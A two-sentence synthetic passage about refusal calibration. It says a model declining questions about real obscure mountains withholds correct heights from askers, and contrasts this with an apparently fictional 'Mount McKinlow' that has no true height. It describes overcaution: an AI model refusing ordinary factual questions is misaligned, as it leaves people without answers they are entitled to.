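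When a model declines to answer questions about real but obscure mountains, it can withhold a correct height from the people asking. This cannot happen with Mount McKinlow, because it has no correct height.
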